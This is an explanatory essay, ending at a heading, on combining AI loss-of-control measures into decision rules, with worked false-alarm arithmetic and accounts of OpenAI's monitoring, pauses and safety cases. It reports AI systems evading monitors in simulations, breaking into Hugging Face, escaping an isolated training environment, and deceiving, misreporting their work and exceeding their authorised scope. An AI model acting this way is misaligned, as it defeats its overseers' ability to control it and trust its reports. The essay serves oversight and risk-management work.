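# Combining several measures of AI risk: dashboards, composite scores and decision rules

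## What is being combined, and for which decision

In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Before any such event, the companies that build the most capable AI models and the regulators who supervise them have to decide whether a given model should continue training, be used inside the company or be released to the public. They cannot measure the chance of losing control directly, so they measure what a model can do in tests, how often it misbehaves when it has the opportunity, and how reliably people and monitoring software catch it when it does. These measurements can conflict, so someone has to decide how to combine them.

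A surrogate is a measurable quantity that people watch in place of a risk they cannot observe. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that people need surrogates because loss of control becomes fully observable only once it has happened, when repair may be impossible. Nuclear regulators faced a similar difficulty and have used surrogates for decades, so their practice is a useful standard for judging AI measures.

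### The nuclear precedent

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided how much risk to the public it would accept from a reactor, as Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Later industry guidance puts the first limit at 5 chances in 10 million per year, which is too small to check by counting deaths near a plant.

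So the regulators switched to two measures of what happens at the plant itself. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year of reactor operation that severely damage the core, and the NRC's benchmark for it is 1 in 10,000. Large early release frequency counts only accidents in which a significant amount of radioactive material escapes the containment building before people nearby can evacuate, and its benchmark is 1 in 100,000. Analysts calculate both by probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the ways an accident could unfold and work out the probability of each step. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2011) lets plant owners use the two frequencies when they ask to change a plant. Owners may use the health objectives instead, but they would then have to extend the analysis to harm outside the plant,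 which requires more assumptions.

The substitution is credible because analysts can follow the chain from the surrogate to the harm. Radioactive material has to leave the core and then the building before it can reach the public. NRC staff and contractors assessed that chain for five commercial plants, covering how often the core would be damaged, how well the containment would perform, how large the release would be and what consequences it would have outside the plant (NRC 1991). The staff also worked backwards to arrive at 1 in 100,000, using existing assessments to estimate how rare a large early release has to be for a plant to meet the objective on prompt deaths.

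The same analysis showed that one surrogate was far too strict. The 1986 policy had proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 per year on any "large release", without defining the term. When the staff tested definitions at a representative site, every one made the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and in 1993 the commissioners let them drop the work. By then the NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had written that a surrogate should, among other things, be consistent with the goal above it, simpler than that goal, and not so strict that it amounts to a new policy. They also wanted prevention and containment judged by separate figures, so that no plant could combine an excellent core with a marginal containment.

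The surrogates were still imprecise. In 1990 the commissioners judged the uncertainties too large for the calculated risks to serve as licensing standards, and *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes decades in which such figures informed decisions without becoming formal requirements. A gap that matters a good deal for AI was the lack of an objective for how well people run the plant. The advisers had asked for this as a third objective but conceded that it remained to be developed. The commissioners agreed that operation was vital and told their staff to treat it as a major element of uncertainty.

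### Why the link is weaker for AI

With AI, even the definition of the final harm is disputed. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. The EU's drafters define it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which leaves open whether they can regain it. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, uses the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The Apollo group's scale runs from deviations that are fairly easy to contain up to human extinction, and a surrogate for one end of it may be a poor surrogate for the other.

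The middle of the chain is also missing, because researchers understand too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. Stix and colleagues therefore base their advice on where a model is used and what it has permission to do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites authors who go further and argue that classic probabilistic methods cannot apply to complex systems that include AI, though some of the same literature proposes new forms of those methods. *Affirmative safety* (2024) mentions the NRC's core damage figure as the kind of standard that suits well-understood areas, which do not yet include advanced AI.

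Huang and colleagues came closest to testing the link. They ran 13 models through 29 evaluation tasks and combined the results into one loss-of-control score per model. They then put the models through 400 contained simulations in which a model could pursue a harmful objective and try to escape notice. A case counted as a failure only if the model reached the objective and a monitoring model missed it. Scores and average failure rates correlated at 0.84 across models, and at 0.57 for single models in single scenarios.

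That result gives the score more support than an untested score would have. But the researchers built each scenario from the same ingredients as the score, so some agreement was likely from the start. The failures were also simulated, so the study only links one surrogate to a more elaborate one. Nuclear analysts also rely mostly on modelled accidents, because they have seen few real ones, but their models are based on physics and long records of how plants behave.

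### Three families of measure

The surrogates for loss of control fall into three families, and Huang and colleagues provide a current example of each.

A capability measure shows what a model can do when testers push it to perform at its best. Autonomy tests, for example, gauge whether a model can sustain goal-directed work without human help.

A propensity measure shows how often a model behaves in an unwanted way when it has the chance. The example here is self-preservation, a model's tendency to protect its own continued operation.

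An oversight measure estimates how well people and tools can see, limit and stop what a model does. The researchers have a monitor audit the record of each finished task, and they treat misbehaviour it misses as evidence that the model can escape control.

The families overlap. A missed case depends on the monitor as much as on the model, so a company can improve the reading by changing only the monitor. Huang and colleagues also classify a model's awareness of its situation under evasion, though another analyst might call it a capability. The distinction is still useful, because capability alone would have suggested that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally dangerous. The two models, neither of which is still its developer's newest, performed similarly on the capability tests, but GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely in the simulations and Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to fail. The researchers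 attributed this difference to monitoring evasion.

### What the EU Code asks for

European regulators already work with a similar division. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of July 2025 has a chapter on safety and security, which its chairs call a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. An appendix lists possible sources of large-scale ("systemic") risk under three headings: capabilities, propensities, and affordances together with other sources. Affordances are what a model's configuration and surroundings allow it to do, such as use tools. The third heading includes the level of human oversight, while the ability to evade oversight is listed under capabilities. The glossary defines a source as something that may give rise to risk "alone or in combination with other factors".

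The Code treats capability, propensity and oversight less equally when it comes to decisions. Companies that sign it commit to setting measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers "are defined in terms of model capabilities, and may additionally incorporate model propensities", risk estimates or other suitable metrics. Companies must therefore use capability to define the tiers, but can choose whether to include propensity. The Code doesn't name oversight here, although a company could include it as another suitable metric. Companies may use criteria other than tiers for some risks, but not for the four specified in the Code, which include loss of control.

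Oversight does enter indirectly, because a company judging whether a risk is acceptable has to leave a safety margin for, among other things, safeguards that someone might circumvent or switch off. It is up to the company to describe and justify how it combines capability, propensity and this margin into a verdict. A tier that requires both a dangerous capability and a dangerous propensity would fit the wording, but one based on propensity alone would fit it badly.

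A company must decide whether to continue developing the model, whether to put it on the market and whether to use it. It may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce the risks, which can mean withholding the model, restricting access, withdrawing it or adding safeguards, and then assess the model again.

### Rules that trigger and rules that clear

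A threshold is the value at which a reading starts to count towards a decision. Crossing it always means moving towards danger, so a capability reading crosses by rising and a reading of how much a monitor catches crosses by falling. A trigger rule specifies which readings require someone to act, for instance by pausing training. The same rule can also be written as a clearance rule, which specifies which readings allow work to proceed.

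The same rule can be stated as a condition for proceeding or as a condition for stopping. Suppose a company will release a model only if it can show three safeguards, A, B and C. "Proceed only if all three safeguards are shown" is the same policy as "stop if any one is not shown", because "A and B and C" is false whenever any part of it is false. By one of De Morgan's laws, not (A and B and C) equals (not A) or (not B) or (not C). Under the NRC's 2011 guide, for example, a proposed change to a nuclear plant has to satisfy five principles, including sufficient safety margins and no more than a small increase in risk, and failing any one is enough for the change to be rejected.

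Decision rules are usually named for the condition that triggers action. A disjunctive rule requires someone to act if any one reading crosses its threshold, and a conjunctive rule requires action only if all the specified readings do.

| Name | As a trigger rule | As a clearance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | Stop if any one safeguard is not shown | Proceed only if all three are shown |
| Conjunctive | Stop only if none of the three is shown | Proceed if at least one is shown |

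The equivalence depends on the words "not shown". The rule "stop if any safeguard is shown to have failed" is laxer, because it would let a company go ahead without ever testing safeguard B.

### Detection, false alarms and an invented example

Two numbers describe how well a reading or a rule performs. The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases it flags. Both depend on the threshold. A stricter threshold catches more dangerous models but also stops more safe ones.

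In this invented example, a company takes three readings of every model, one from each family: a score on long autonomous tasks, the rate of unwanted behaviour in tests, and the share of misbehaviour that its monitors miss. Each reading flags 80 out of 100 dangerous models (a detection rate of 0.80) and 10 out of 100 safe ones (a false-alarm rate of 0.10). The three are equally good so that any difference in results between two ways of combining them comes from the method.

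The share of alarms that are correct depends on how many models are dangerous, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates. If 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, one reading of each model produces 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about one alarm in 13 is correct. If half the models are dangerous, most alarms are correct. When readings are combined, the detection and false-alarm rates also depend on how often the readings go wrong on the same models. For real AI measures, nobody knows the detection rate for loss of control, because measuring it would require a set of models already known to be dangerous in that way, and the available substitute is simulated failures.

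Companies and regulators can turn the three readings into a decision in five broad ways:

- They can act as soon as any one reading crosses its threshold, accepting more false alarms in order to miss less.
- They can act only when several readings cross together, on the view that harm needs several conditions at once; risk managers who pair a key risk indicator, for the size of a danger, with a key control indicator, for the strength of the safeguard, think along similar lines.
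- They can add the readings into a composite score, a single number that a fixed formula produces, usually with weights.
- They can set the readings side by side on a dashboard, without merging them, and leave the verdict to people.
- They can feed the readings into a causal model that estimates the probability of harm step by step, much as nuclear analysts do.

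## Acting when any one measure crosses its threshold

The main argument for a disjunctive rule, under which any single crossing requires action, is that tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. Testers who see a model break into a well-defended network know that it can, but if it fails, they may have prompted it badly or given it poor tools, or the model may have held back. Positive results can also be wrong, for instance when a grading program credits a task the model never finished, but testers can check what the model did, whereas they have no record of an ability that the test didn't draw out. So a company that lets several good readings outweigh one bad reading may be letting weak evidence outweigh strong evidence.

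In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work even though nobody had shown that a model had crossed a threshold. The company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, set two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model above the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Above the Critical threshold it also needs safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to deploy the model. On 7 August OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had performed so well in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release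 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting on this kind of uncertainty is cautious, but it will probably happen more often as models improve.

Another argument for this rule is that a needless pause is much easier to undo than a failure to act in time. A company can lift a pause after a few weeks, but it can't take back a model that someone has already copied.

A disjunctive rule also makes it harder for people to rationalize not acting. A manager who wants to release a model can't use five good readings to excuse a bad one. They have to dispute the bad reading or move its threshold, and colleagues will notice either of those more easily than a generous overall judgement.

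### The arithmetic

Suppose the three readings in the invented example err independently. The disjunctive rule then misses a dangerous model only if all three readings miss it, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, so the detection rate is 0.992. A safe model avoids an alarm only if all three readings stay below their thresholds, which has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729, so the false-alarm rate is 0.271.

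If each of n readings has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the rule detects 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ of the dangerous models and stops 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of the safe ones. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous.

| Number of readings | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Safe models stopped, out of 990 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 99 | 1 in 13 |
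| 3 | 0.992 | 0.271 | 268 | 1 in 28 |
| 10 | over 0.9999 | 0.651 | 645 | 1 in 65 |
| 20 | over 0.9999 | 0.878 | 870 | 1 in 88 |

Going from one reading to three catches about two more dangerous models and stops 169 more safe ones. That is roughly 88 needless stops for each extra dangerous model caught, which is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is at least that many times as bad as stopping a safe one. Beyond three readings, detection barely improves while false alarms keep rising. If each of the 29 evaluation tasks used by Huang and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 0.10, a company that treated each task as a separate trigger would stop 95% of its safe models.

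These figures assume that the three readings make errors independently. If all three always went wrong on the same models, the rule would perform like a single reading. Real readings probably fall between these two cases, so the rule will usually produce fewer false alarms and catch fewer dangerous models than the table suggests.

### What repeated alarms do to the people who respond

With three readings, 27 of every 28 alarms in the example are false, so staff have good reason to expect that the next one will be false too. They may check it less carefully or take longer to respond. This alarm fatigue can cancel the benefit of the extra readings. If staff wrongly dismiss one in five correct alarms, the detection rate drops from 0.992 to about 0.79, which is slightly lower than the rate for a single reading when staff take all its alarms seriously.

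The size of this effect at AI companies is unclear. OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate with its August rules, so outsiders can't tell from the rules how many alerts its staff must clear for each real problem.

### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

The rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, come close to a disjunctive system, though OpenAI doesn't use that term. They followed the Astra finding and an incident in July, when agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The paper describes three safeguards. Monitoring detects worrying behaviour so that people can respond, alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, and security limits what a model can reach.

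A shortfall in a single safeguard could delay work. Many Astra workloads stayed paused because their computing environments did not yet meet the new security standard. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) on hold while it checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. It required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its model Sol. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place.

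The clearest trigger rule covers alarms raised during this work. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

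OpenAI's rule is strict because an ambiguous alarm stops the work before anyone has confirmed a problem. If staff had to confirm a problem first, the model could carry on while they argued about the alarm. The weak point is the word "expects", because a person still has to carry out the pause.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the compute used to run models rather than update them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, so the effect on its overall budget is unknown. OpenAI said the stricter security requirements also brought great cost and delays to its research.

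In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The alarm was correct, but a company that expected to lose 11 days to every false alarm would soon want fewer alarms.

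### The safety-case proposal

On 29 September OpenAI proposed guidelines for deciding whether a training run is safe enough to go ahead. It wants to work towards safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, to training. It called them an "aspirational north star" because it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

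The proposal covers only reinforcement learning and has three parts, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- **Alignment training:** developers should clean up training data and avoid rewarding models for cheating. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and set thresholds that block the run.
- **Containment:** developers should attack their own isolated environments repeatedly, using models from current training runs, to find and close any gaps.
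- **Monitoring:** live monitoring should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, and a priority alert should page someone and automatically pause the run.

The automatic pause would remove the weak point in the August rule. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order.

Senior leaders would also have to approve a run. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that they include the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. If any one of them can block the run, this is a disjunctive rule applied to people. He favours having many such vetoes and would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

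A safety case is only partly disjunctive, though. Crossing a blocking threshold stops a run regardless of the other measures' values, but in the overall argument, strong containment can make up for doubts about alignment. OpenAI's policy statement of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), takes this approach. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to more of the world. At each stage it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient. Its rule for serious alarms is nearly disjunctive, but it uses a broader judgement to decide whether to move a model to the next stage.

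### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before the safety-case proposal, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised, without checking with them first. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users about its work.

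The results on these propensity measures were enough for OpenAI to stop the release, even though the model had improved elsewhere. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Under a composite score, that gain could have offset some of the deception.

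The case is weaker evidence for a disjunctive rule than it first appears. The model fell short in two areas, so a rule requiring two bad readings would also have stopped it. OpenAI already suspected that the Astra line had Critical cyber capability and may therefore have judged deception more harshly, which would make the decision partly conjunctive. The pause was also a fairly small setback. thezvi points out that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. A better test of the rule would be a single bad reading on a model the company badly needed to release.

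### The pressure to loosen thresholds

Each false alarm gives a company a reason to make its thresholds less sensitive, and competition adds to that pressure. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI later said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements, after certain checks, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So far the changes have mostly made the rules stricter, as OpenAI's did after the events of the summer, but companies that set their own thresholds can also loosen them.

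InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds for AI companies. Every company would have to prove its safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

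### Fewer false alarms, and milder responses to them

A company can keep the disjunctive rule and reduce false alarms by setting each threshold at a more extreme value. To bring the combined false-alarm rate of three independent readings down to 0.10, it must lower each reading's rate from 0.10 to about 0.035. Each reading will then miss more dangerous models, by an amount that depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width, each reading's detection rate falls from 0.80 to about 0.62. The three together still catch about 0.945 of the dangerous models, compared with 0.80 for a single reading with the same 0.10 false-alarm rate. The rule therefore keeps most of its advantage if the readings are independent and the company sets the thresholds before it sees the results.

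The other remedy is to make the first response milder, so that one crossing requires an investigation and the company stops the model only if the investigation fails to clear it. Suppose that, among the models the three original readings flag, investigators clear 90% of the safe ones and 5% of the dangerous ones. The company would investigate about 278 of the 1,000 models and stop about 27 safe ones instead of 268. Overall detection would fall from 0.992 to 0.942.

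OpenAI's monitoring works roughly like this. OpenAI tells developers who use its models that a flag means an agent's actions need review and does not establish that anything went wrong. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that, inside the company, OpenAI accepts some false alarms from the first layer of monitoring so that it misses less. An AI reviewer and then an investigating agent examine what that layer flags. Diario TI's *OpenAI* adds that, for sensitive work, another automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the first layer doesn't flag, which lets it estimate what that layer misses. The most sensitive training runs go straight to the reviewer.

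Each added stage also creates another chance to dismiss a real problem, because an alarm must pass every check before anyone stops the model. If three stages each pass on 95% of real problems and make mistakes independently, only about 86% of real problems reach a person. The 30-minute rule limits wrongful dismissals at the last step by requiring people to pause the work if they are still unsure, but it doesn't help if an automated stage has already dismissed the alarm.

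## Acting only when several measures cross together

An AI model can escape control and do serious harm only if three conditions hold at once: it is able to do the harm, it tends towards doing it, and people and their tools fail to stop it. A model that could break into a well-defended network but never tries does no damage, and neither does one that keeps trying and fails. This is the causal argument for a conjunctive rule, which requires action only when all the measures cross their thresholds, because one bad reading suggests only that one of the three conditions holds.

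The simulations by Huang and colleagues are consistent with this, since two models of about equal capability failed at different rates. In the invented example, suppose each reading tracks one of the three conditions and crosses its threshold for 80% of the models that meet its condition and 10% of those that don't. Models that are capable and inclined to misbehave, but whose overseers reliably stop them, are safe as things stand. A disjunctive rule would still halt 96% of them, while a conjunctive rule would halt only 6%.

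People can reasonably disagree about whether those extra stops are needless. Such a model could do harm if a single monitor failed, which is a good reason to worry about it. But a nuclear reactor's core can always melt, and regulators still license reactors because other systems prevent or contain a meltdown.

The condition about propensity is the hardest to apply, because even a very low rate of misbehaviour can be enough to cause harm. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks will probably look harmless in a test of 1,000. If people give it a million tasks a day, it will misbehave about ten times a day. The propensity threshold therefore has to fall as a model gains abilities and users, or the conjunctive rule will gradually become too lax.

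### Requiring two readings or all three

A company can also choose a k-of-n rule, which requires action if at least k of n readings cross. If the readings err independently and each crosses with probability p, the chance that at least k cross is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j readings out of n. In the original example, setting p to 0.80 gives the detection rate, and 0.10 gives the false-alarm rate.

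If at least two of the three readings must cross the threshold, the detection rate is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896 and the false-alarm rate is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. If all three must cross, the rates are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.1³ = 0.001. The table again assumes 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous models caught, out of 10 | Safe models stopped, out of 990 | Share of alarms that are correct |
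|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.992 | 0.271 | 9.9 | 268 | 1 in 28 |
| Two of three | 0.896 | 0.028 | 9.0 | 28 | 1 in 4 |
| All three | 0.512 | 0.001 | 5.1 | 1 | 5 in 6 |

The conjunctive rule almost never stops a safe model, but it misses nearly half of the dangerous ones. It would miss more if conditions were added, catching 33% of dangerous models with five readings and 11% with ten. The two-of-three rule stops fewer safe models and misses fewer dangerous ones than a single reading does, because it fails only when at least two readings are wrong at once.

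The best rule depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with stopping a safe one. Moving from "any one" to "two of three" avoids stopping about 250 safe models for each additional dangerous model missed. Moving from "two of three" to "all three" avoids stopping only seven. So a company should act on any one reading if it thinks a miss is more than 250 times as bad as a needless stop, and on two of three if it thinks a miss is between seven and 250 times as bad. It should require all three only if it thinks a miss is less than seven times as bad, which is hard to believe when the danger is loss of control. If half of all models were dangerous, the 250 would fall to about 2.5, so the case for waiting for a second reading is much stronger when dangerous models are rare.

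### Safety arguments that can each clear a model

A conjunctive rule restricts a developer only when every measure crosses its threshold, so the developer can go ahead if any one of several safety arguments holds. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several such arguments: a model may be unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures may prevent it from causing one, or the model may be trustworthy enough not to cause one. Each argument denies one of the three causal conditions for a catastrophe, so each would be sufficient if it were true.

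Feakins and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute built directly on Clymer's framework. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) endorses much the same hierarchy of inability, control and alignment, but criticises a common form of the inability argument, which holds that a model cannot cause harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) if it lacks stealth and awareness of its situation. The paper objects that nobody had proved that every path to harm requires both. Safety engineers normally list the hazards and the paths to them before arguing about each. The paper adds that RobotCorp, a complete safety case it examined, fills this gap by going through the paths and adding controls.

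That criticism applies to any rule that requires several conditions to be met together. If harm can occur without one of them, the rule will miss the cases where it does, even if every measurement is accurate.

The inability argument was the easiest to make while models were weak. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, follow Clymer in expecting it to stop working once a model is capable enough, at which point developers need positive evidence that the model won't cause harm. OpenAI reached that point in cybersecurity when it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It can't simply switch to one of the other arguments. In its November policy statement, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on isolated environments alone. It therefore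 uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm.

Three possible arguments also give a developer three chances to be wrong. If the developer would wrongly accept each argument for 20% of dangerous models, and the mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one for 49% of them. This is the conjunctive rule's miss rate again, because one wrongly accepted argument is enough to prevent action.

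### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

The most practical version of the conjunctive rule uses only two readings. Campos and colleagues, at the organisation SaferAI, pair a key risk indicator (the size of a danger) with a key control indicator (the strength of the safeguards). Developers would build each pair in four steps:

1. They set a risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk they commit not to exceed. It could be a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
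2. They model how the harm could come about, step by step, and estimate the probability of each step. Experts might be asked, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points.
3. They choose a risk threshold, x, and use the model to work out the minimum level of control, y, that keeps the risk within the tolerance. Any two of the tolerance, x and y determine the third.
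4. They measure both indicators repeatedly. If the risk indicator reaches x, control must be at least y, and if the developers can't achieve that, they must put development on hold.

The trigger rule is therefore "stop if risk is at x and control is below y", and the clearance rule is "proceed if risk is below x or control is at least y".

The paper illustrates this with a fictional example that pairs a test score with a security level. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain security level 3, on a scale that measures how hard the model is to steal. The aim is to keep the chance of roughly $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. The developer could go ahead with a model that scores 70% if security is at level 3, or with one that scores 50% if security is at level 2. It would have to stop if the model scored 70% and security was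 only at level 2.

This rule still requires action after a single crossing, because a developer whose model reaches x must bring control up to y. Campos and colleagues want developers to forecast the crossing before the main training run, while they still have time to build the safeguards. Control can also fall below y without any change in the model. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone finding a new way to get dangerous help from a model already in use.

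If no available safeguard reaches y, the control half of the condition is always met, and the rule becomes a plain limit on capability. Campos and colleagues expected this to be common, because developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks and can mainly adjust how capable their models are. Nobody yet knows the right numbers to put into the rule, and Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given level of control keeps the risk within the tolerance.

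OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds, each requiring proven safeguards, has the same form as the paired rule. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes focusing the test at the first threshold on monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had called on developers eight days earlier to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold.

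OpenAI pairs a measure of capability, perplexity, with a measure of control, and both have problems. InfoCom reports that OpenAI calculates its published perplexity values with its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. If that continues, a model that crosses the risk threshold will tend to cross the control threshold too, and developers will have to keep improving their monitoring just to monitor models as well as they do now.

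### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

Some published schemes count how many warning signs appear together. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, they list seven indicators:

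- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that works in training but is not the intended one
- drift in a model's behaviour over time

They then define six warning levels, from 0 (nobody has observed any of these signs) to 5 (an emergency). In the table, "production" means real use rather than research.

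| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Signs appear only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator; behaviour in real use remains sporadic |
| 3 | Consistent patterns of production incidents; two or more indicators in the same system or context; signs becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems able to operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
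| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale; systems pursuing misaligned goals on their own, with cascading effects |

Levels 3 and 4 contain k-of-n rules, two of seven and three of seven. If errors are independent and the detection and false-alarm rates match the invented example, the two-of-seven rule would catch over 99.9% of dangerous systems and flag 15% of safe ones. The three-of-seven rule would still catch 99.5% and flag only 2.6%. The calculation behind this excellent result assumes that a dangerous system tends to show all seven signs and that each sign is separate evidence.

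The Institute's definitions of scheming and self-preservation overlap too much for the two to count as independent indicators. Scheming includes planning to preserve a model's objectives across updates, and self-preservation includes a model preserving its goals when someone tries to modify them. A model that protects its goals from an update therefore shows both indicators through one behaviour.

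It is also unclear whether a warning must meet all of a level's conditions or only one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues join the main conditions within levels 3 and 4 with "and/or", and separate some level 4 conditions with only a semicolon. If one condition is enough, two indicators in a single laboratory test would put the warning at level 3, even though level 1 is meant for signs seen only in research. The paper describes such tests, including one in which models showed both scheming and self-preservation. If all the conditions are necessary, laboratory findings could never reach level 3, however many indicators they combined. The executive summary does not settle the matter, because its version of level 3 mentions only production incidents and leaves out the two-indicator condition.

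Depending on how the levels are read, the July break-in at Hugging Face could count as level 2 or level 4. It fits level 2 as an isolated incident outside the laboratory, but an intrusion into another company's systems is arguably measurable harm, which is on the list for level 4. The authors take no position on the current level. A regulator who wanted to attach duties to these levels would first have to replace each "and/or" with either "and" or "or".

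Waiting for signs to accumulate also delays the response. According to the paper, the systems concerned may already be in use at scale by level 4, and AI systems can act faster than people can respond.

### OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers

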